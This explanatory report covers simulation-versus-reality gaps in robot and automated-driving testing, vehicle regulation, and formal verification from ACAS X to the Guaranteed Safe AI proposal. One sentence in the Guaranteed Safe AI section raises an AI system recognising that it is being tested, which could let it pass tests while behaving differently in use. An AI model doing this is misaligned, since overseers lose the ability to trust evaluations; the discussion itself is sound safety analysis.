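Simulated and real results agree less well on single attempts than on averages. In *SO-101 Bench*, the simulated and real attempts had the same outcome between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the controller. The low end is not much better than the 50% expected from two fair coins. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the controller succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot. One controller put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones, in large part because the real plastic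 bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the robot touched it.

The studies also use few controllers and few trials. With three controllers, simulated and real results that were unrelated would still give a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time. A controller that succeeds in 14 of 20 real attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 46 to 88%, so 20 attempts are too few to detect a gap of 10 points. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which tested robots on soft toys and ropes, used 16 to 27 attempts per controller and attributed part of the mismatch between simulation and reality to that small number. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could check its simulated ranking against real results on only one task.

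Some set-up choices can also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the simulator received the first image and the controller's sequence of actions, then predicted what would happen. The controller therefore never had to react to simulated images. In their robot-arm tests, Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until their controllers performed as well as possible.

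All of these success rates are far below what a safety case would need. A simulator that is useful for distinguishing controllers with success rates of 60% and 80% may not help distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

### A simulated humanoid and a factory robot

Two results from November 2026 support very different claims because one comes from simulation and the other from production lines. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The same month, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

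The simulated result is evidence that a general-purpose language model can turn instructions and feedback into movements that work under the simulator's physics. Based on 100 episodes, the model's true success rate in that simulator is probably between 51 and 71%. The test did not measure the gap between simulation and reality, so it doesn't show how often a real humanoid would succeed. It is still a fair way to compare language models if their ranking in simulation holds on real robots, as it did in the paired studies.

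The factory result includes the real friction, delays and lighting, so there is no gap to estimate for those lines and parts. But it comes from a proof of concept at one company, and it doesn't show how the robot would do with other parts or in a warehouse. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of attempts. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 20%, while with 960 in 1,000 it would probably be no higher than about 5%. A 4% failure rate also doesn't measure harm, since dropping a part and hitting a worker would each count as one failure.

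### What researchers measure in simulated driving

Developers of automated vehicles depend on simulation more than most robot makers, because failures on public roads can kill people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, by researchers in Munich, sorted 235 peer-reviewed studies by what they measured and what they compared it with. Of these, 84 examined only perception, meaning what the cameras and other sensors detect. Another 51 examined the layout and conditions of driving scenes, and 21 examined steering, braking and vehicle motion.

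| What the study compared | Studies (of 235) |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or detected objects | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed and path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| All four | 3 |

Simulated images can differ from real ones without changing how the car drives, and a change in driving may not change the test result. Near the pass/fail limit, a small difference in driving is enough to change the result. At 20 m/s, a simulated car that starts braking 0.1 s sooner than the real one stops in 2 m less, so a test it passes with 1 m to spare would end in a collision on the road. Few studies trace an error from the images through the driving to the test result, so the effect of better images on the result is often unknown.

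Many studies did not use a real vehicle as the reference. Of the studies that modelled steering, braking and vehicle motion, about 43% used one. Fifty of the 235 studies (21%) combined physical experiments with a reference in which the scene, the sensing and the control of the car were all real. Another 14 compared their simulation only with another simulation, and 40 had no reference for any of the three. These counts leave out companies' unpublished work, which may include much more testing on real vehicles.

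### What sensor and traffic models leave out

A simulation of a camera or laser scanner (lidar) has to reproduce the sensor as well as the scene. Rain, fog and spray from other vehicles weaken and scatter laser light, and some pulses never return. Researchers have modelled these effects, but they usually fit the models to measurements of particular sensors in particular weather. If a model leaves out spray, the driving software gets a clear view of a lorry that a real sensor might partly lose.

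Other road users are harder to model, because they react. The simplest approach is to replay a recorded drive and let new software control the test car. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the replayed driver behind does not slow down in response, and the simulator reports a crash that a real driver would have avoided. Conversely, if another driver gave way in the recording because the test car was slowing, the replayed driver still gives way when the new software speeds up, and the simulator reports a safe pass even though a real driver might not have yielded.

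The Munich researchers call a failure that happens only in simulation a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time, and a pass that happens only in simulation false confidence, which can put a dangerous car on the road. They recommend that studies report how often each occurs. Developers can reduce both by giving the simulated drivers rules for reacting, or by training them on recorded traffic. These models reproduce common behaviour best, so they may miss behaviour that causes crashes, such as a driver looking at a phone.

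A car company can also use some real components in a simulated test. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track while its software receives signals from virtual traffic. The brakes and tyres are real, but the virtual pedestrians still move only as programmed.

### How developers use simulation in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers use simulation for several parts of it. They rerun recorded drives with each new version of the software to check that it has not become worse, and they vary the speeds, distances and timing in dangerous scenes. They also use simulation to estimate how a car would perform in situations that nobody would stage with real people.

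In the 2021 paper *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. When the simulated car replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, no crash occurred. When it replaced the other vehicle, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit it from behind.

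This is good evidence that the software would not repeat the mistakes that led to those deaths, such as speeding or running a red light. It is weaker evidence about deaths overall, because the study could include only crashes that human drivers had caused, and software may make mistakes that never appear in records of human driving.

### Simulators that are themselves neural networks

Building a detailed virtual street by hand takes a long time, and the result often looks artificial. Some newer simulators are instead neural networks trained on video. The network receives the current camera images and the vehicle's or robot's next movement, and generates the images that should follow. The controller responds to those images with another movement, which is fed back into the network. Engineers can check a neural surrogate of a physics solver against the solver itself, but these networks don't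 imitate a solver. Numerical verification can't be applied to them because nobody has written down the equations.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives examples from driving. GAIA-3 is a video network from the British company Wayve, and its listed uses include testing controllers. OmniDreams generates only the sensor data and runs inside AlpaSim, a simulator with separate programs for traffic and physics. This separation lets engineers check the braking model on its own, regardless of image quality.

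The main advantage of these networks is the variety of scenes they can generate. Google DeepMind's team edited photographs of a robot's workspace to add new objects or hazards, and its network generated video of what would happen next. In one video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. In another, it reached for a block and touched a person's hand. The team then set up the same scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The simulator only had to identify possible failures, because the team checked them with physical tests.

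The same team reported the network's mistakes, including a video in which an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects was difficult to simulate, and each run lasted only eight seconds. A car at motorway speed covers about 250 m in that time, so a run of that length could include an emergency stop but not a whole journey.

Researchers test the realism of such simulators in several ways. Some compare the statistics of generated and real images, but this can miss important errors, because a video may look real even if a pedestrian is half a metre too far away. Others check whether an object detector finds the same objects in both. Matched trials with real controllers are the most direct test, but the survey warns that their results depend on which controllers were used. A new controller may reach situations missing from the network's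 training data, or exploit a flaw in the network.

Errors in these networks can also grow, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. An error that grows by 1% per step is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and almost 40 times as large after 368. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studied this in networks that predict the motion of a four-legged robot at 50 steps a second. Networks trained to predict a single step did so more accurately than networks trained on longer runs, but after two seconds their error was 2.6 times as large.

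Better prediction did not reliably produce better controllers either. Singh gave 18 copies of a published network extra training on data from a conventional physics simulator. All 18 then predicted that simulator's motion more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But controllers trained inside 13 of the copies still failed in the physics simulator. A likely explanation is that training led the controllers into situations where the networks were wrong. The study used no real robot, so it measures the gap between two simulators, and it tested only one gait on flat ground. Its results are still a strong reason not to judge a neural simulator by its accuracy on recorded data.

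The network's uncertainty estimates were a poor safeguard. They ranked predictions well by reliability, but the true outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, compared with the 68% expected from correct estimates. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, concludes that a score from such a simulator represents real performance only once it agrees with real trials.

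### What the rules ask for

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how this works for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in August 2022, it covers small series of vehicles for uses such as driverless shuttles in a defined area and automated valet parking. Manufacturers can support an application with simulation, but they must show that their virtual toolchain, the set of linked simulation programs, is credible.

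The regulation covers the toolchain's capability, accuracy and correctness, its users' skills, and its fitness for the conditions the vehicle will drive in. The manufacturer has to document the toolchain's versions, data sources, assumptions and known limits. It must then check the code and calculations, identify the inputs that most affect the results, compare simulated results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty. The scenarios for this comparison should cover as many of the vehicle's operating conditions as possible.

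Much of this resembles NASA's list of credibility factors. The important difference is that an outside authority examines the evidence and can ask for more. The regulation sets no general limit on the simulator's error, which is reasonable because the tolerable error depends on the margin in each test, but the authority must then judge whether the manufacturer's own limit is strict enough. The approval also includes physical tests, so simulation is never the only evidence.

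A United Nations forum of governments writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. The forum's guidelines on its New Assessment/Test Method for automated driving combine simulation with track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after sale. Each is meant to make up for weaknesses in the others. The Munich researchers point out that someone still has to turn such aims into measurable limits for particular claims.

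The United States has no comparable approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads, and California requires permits. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. A developer's simulator therefore gets much less outside scrutiny before deployment than in Europe, and regulators rely more on how vehicles perform on the road.

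### Do simulated miles show that a car is safe?

Waymo reported in 2020 that its software had driven 15 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on public roads. Part of the argument for counting simulated miles is that most real miles are uneventful, while a simulator can present a child running into the road a thousand times in an hour, varying the speed and distance each time. Engineers can also test the next version of the software in simulation before anybody rides in it. Supporters can add that, in paired trials, controllers ranked similarly in simulation and on real robots, so a version that does much better in simulation is probably better on the road.

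These are good arguments for simulating a great deal, but they don't make the number of simulated miles evidence of safety. As with the million simulated stops, the limit on the real death rate would still depend on the unknown gap between simulation and reality. The developers have also spent years fixing failures they found in their simulator, which makes the car better but the simulator a less independent test of it, as with the lucky winner among the 1,000 controllers.

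Testing in simulation also cannot show how a controller will handle events that nobody has put in the simulator. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software mistook the event for a side collision and pulled over out of traffic, dragging her about 6 m. A simulation could have revealed this error only if it had included a person trapped under the car and a sensor model that reproduced what the car could detect there.

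Simulated failures also deserve more weight than simulated passes. If a simulated car hits a cyclist, engineers can examine the case, repeat it on a track with a dummy and fix the software if the failure is real, so the finding is valuable even if the simulator is often wrong. A simulated pass is harder to check because it gives engineers no specific event to investigate. The most defensible use of simulated miles is therefore to search for failures.

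Developers could make simulated miles stronger evidence of safety by using the simulator to predict something they can later measure. Before starting in a new city, a company could publish how many minor collisions its simulator predicts per million miles, then compare that figure with the collision reports it already has to file. If the simulator predicted 10 in the first 10 million miles and 25 occurred, it would have underestimated minor collisions in that city by a factor of about 2.5. Deaths would still be too rare to check this way, and the simulator's error for them could be quite different.

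## Mathematical proofs about models of physical systems

A mathematical proof can cover every behaviour a model allows, including those nobody would think to simulate, whereas even billions of simulated miles only sample what a simulator could produce. In formal verification, engineers write the model and its safety requirement in a logical language, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The resulting theorem is about the model, so it does not narrow the simulation-to-reality gap.

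### Two premises

To get from such a theorem to a safe machine, engineers need two premises:

1. Every behaviour of the model is safe.
2. Every behaviour of the machine is a behaviour of the model.

A machine is safe if every behaviour of its model is safe and the model includes every behaviour of the machine. Engineers can prove the first premise because a model is a mathematical object, but the second is a claim about the physical world and can be supported only by physical evidence. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), which summarises one method for such proofs, states that a proof about a model implies that the machine is safe only as far as the model is adequate.

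For example, suppose the model of the stopping car assumes that the car travels at no more than 20 m/s, starts braking within 0.5 s, and always has a friction coefficient of at least 0.7. The car covers at most 10 m before it starts braking. While it brakes, the square of its speed falls by at least 2 × 0.7 × 9.81, or 13.7 m²/s², for every metre travelled. The square starts at 400 m²/s² or less, so it reaches zero within 29.2 m. The car therefore always stops within 39.2 m, which meets the 40 m limit.

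This proof covers every friction pattern that stays above the bound, including a road whose friction jumps between 0.7 and 0.9 every few centimetres. A Monte Carlo analysis that sampled a million such patterns would still leave infinitely many untested.

On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car needs 214 m to stop and passes the 40 m mark at 18.5 m/s. The proof contains no mistake, but its second premise is false because the model doesn't include roads that slippery. The reasoning for leaving a number conversion unprotected on Ariane 501 had a similar weakness, since it relied on a limit that held for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's.

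Engineers can overapproximate a machine, which means letting the model allow more behaviours than the machine has. This makes it more believable that the model covers everything the machine does, but it also makes the model harder to prove safe. If a braking model allows friction coefficients down to 0.1, for example, the car provably stops within 40 m only from speeds up to 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). Widening a range also doesn't account for things the model leaves out, such as an unbraked trailer.

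### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

The FAA developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. It chooses among 16 such advisories using a computer-optimised table of scores. The goal is to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

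The ACAS X advisory table is too large for a direct proof, so in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out a safe region for each advisory. The region contains the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory always avoids a near collision. They proved the regions safe with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table's choice at all 648.6 billion grid points.

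The proofs assume that neither aircraft turns, that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and that ACAS X has exact measurements of both aircraft's positions and speeds. They also assume that the pilot starts to comply within 5 s and accelerates at a quarter of g or more. For the most urgent advisories, the figures are 3 s and a third of g.

A simplified case shows how much the safety of an advisory depends on the pilot's response. Two aircraft fly level at the same height and close at 800 ft/s. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min. If the pilot flies level for 5 s and then complies, gaining 100 ft takes another 5.6 s, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start at least about 9,000 ft apart. From that distance, a pilot who waits 8 s before complying has climbed 26 ft when the intruder comes within 500 ft. Pilots may also not comply at all. In 2002 two aircraft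 collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller.

With a 3 s response, 2.3% of the grid points were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another one was. For a pilot who responds immediately, 2.4% were. In one immediate-response counterexample, the pilot was climbing and would have passed the intruder safely, but the table's advice to stop climbing led to a near collision about 20 s later. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began improving.

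Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were less alarming, because the model assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, while ACAS X can correct it later. When *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for a later correction, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. The paper also reported that the ACAS X team had independently found one of the flaws by simulation. The comparison was a thorough test of the table rather than a proof about it, because it covered only the grid points, and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight.

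*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies in a straight line. It treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre, and proves that under stated conditions the other aircraft can always avoid it. This is an improvement, but the proof still has to limit the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy is certain to escape a more agile aircraft. It also shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to fly it.

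### Checking the model while the machine runs

Engineers can test during operation whether the real system matches the model. Because every model deviates from the real world, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a further proof to turn the verified model into a monitor, a small program that runs on the machine. In each control cycle, the monitor checks whether the model allows the change between the previous measurements and the latest ones, and whether the safety proof covers the controller's next command. If either check fails, the machine switches to a simple fallback action chosen in advance for its safety. The main controller needs no proof of its own, so it could be a neural network.

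Suppose the car's monitor runs every 0.1 s. Under the model, a braking car loses at least 0.69 m/s in that time. If it loses only 0.1 m/s, the road is more slippery than the model allows.

A car rolling at 20 m/s behaves much the same on ice as on dry asphalt, so the monitor can detect the ice only once the car brakes, 30 m from the obstacle. By then the obvious fallback, braking, has already failed. A drone whose battery drains faster than its model allows is in a better position because it can land while it still has some charge. A monitor is most useful when the mismatch appears early and the fallback does not depend on the assumption that failed.

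Sensor error makes the check less precise. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, the measured change can be wrong by 0.4 m/s, and a friction of 0.3 can be measured as 0.7. If the readings are a second apart, the check can miss only frictions between about 0.66 and 0.7, but on ice the car travels nearly 20 m in that second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors give incomplete information. The monitor can then allow for sensor error, but engineers still have to know how large that error can be.

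Some variables have no sensor. A car with a growing crack in a brake disc stops as the model predicts until the disc breaks, so every check passes until then.

Part of the second premise, that the control program matches the controller in the model, can be proved. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes tools that extend a proof about the model to the program that runs, and there is follow-up work on ground robots. Engineers still need measurements to check the model's assumptions about the tyres, road and sensors.

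### A proposal for AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to advanced AI. It argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure and the system may recognise that it is being tested. Under the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI or its output meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability of harm.

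They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, like the video networks that generate driving scenes. At level 3, human experts have checked every part of the model. At level 4, the model is a proven overapproximation of the laws of physics. Nobody can predict people accurately, so the model would include a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of them. The ACAS X game treats the intruder in much the same way.

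They also give a simple formula for an imperfect model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance ε of a mismatch between model and system is one in 10,000 at each step, the chance of no mismatch is 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000, which is under three hours at one step per second. A 99.9% chance over 10,000 steps requires an ε of about one in ten million. By the rule of three, engineers would need to observe some 30 million steps without a mismatch to support that ε, and this would take nearly a year in the conditions of use.

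### Can anyone build such a world model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody can formally prove AI systems safe against the threats that matter most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about the real world would need an accurate model and detailed data on its starting state. One of Dickson's examples is proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, which would require such a model of the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection, noting that much of human biology is not yet understood.

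Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers. A world model can include its own uncertainty. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that the world is predictable enough to model. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The second answer is the weakest. A guarantee has to cover every route to harm, while a dangerous plan can succeed through just one, and people may not be able to check a model inside an AI. The third answer is correct, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

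Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, gave a more practical reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, for example by stating only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. To rule out a dangerous virus, she says, it is enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, with no need to simulate a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The overapproximation is clever, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another, inserting a harmful sequence directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

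Ammann would also add a run-time monitor with a fallback. She considers the approach best suited to well-understood settings such as power grids, and a poor fit for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the approach's supporters cite closed, well-understood settings to show that it is feasible, but the dangers of AI in general to show that it is needed. This is a fair criticism of the overall case for the programme. He also called monitoring pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the second premise, which the monitor is meant to check.

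The proposal is most convincing when engineers narrow what they try to prove. In a reply to Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, argued that people should design systems so that their safety can be proved. For DNA, he suggested a synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. The proof then has to cover the machine, which engineers can build and inspect, while biologists separately judge which sequences belong on the list.

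### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of labor. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too costly for most production software. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that language models are well suited to this work because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

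The human effort required is now falling fast. In February 2026 Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, reported that AI had translated 1,276 formal statements from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human work. It estimated that the job would have taken about 2.75 person-years by hand, roughly 350 times as much work.

A proof about software also depends on the physical chip carrying out instructions as modeled. Chip makers design and test their products to do this, so the proof is strong evidence about how the program will run on a real computer. Roads, weather and pilots do not match their models this closely, so proofs about systems that involve them are weaker evidence about real behavior.

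Proofs that take less work can help a little in matching a model to the real system, because engineers can try more cautious models and redo a proof whenever a measurement contradicts an assumption. They also learn from the proof what to measure. For a proof that a car will stop in time, that is the car's top speed, its longest braking delay and the lowest friction it will meet. A computer can recheck this proof for a new friction bound in seconds, but finding the right bound means measuring real roads in winter.
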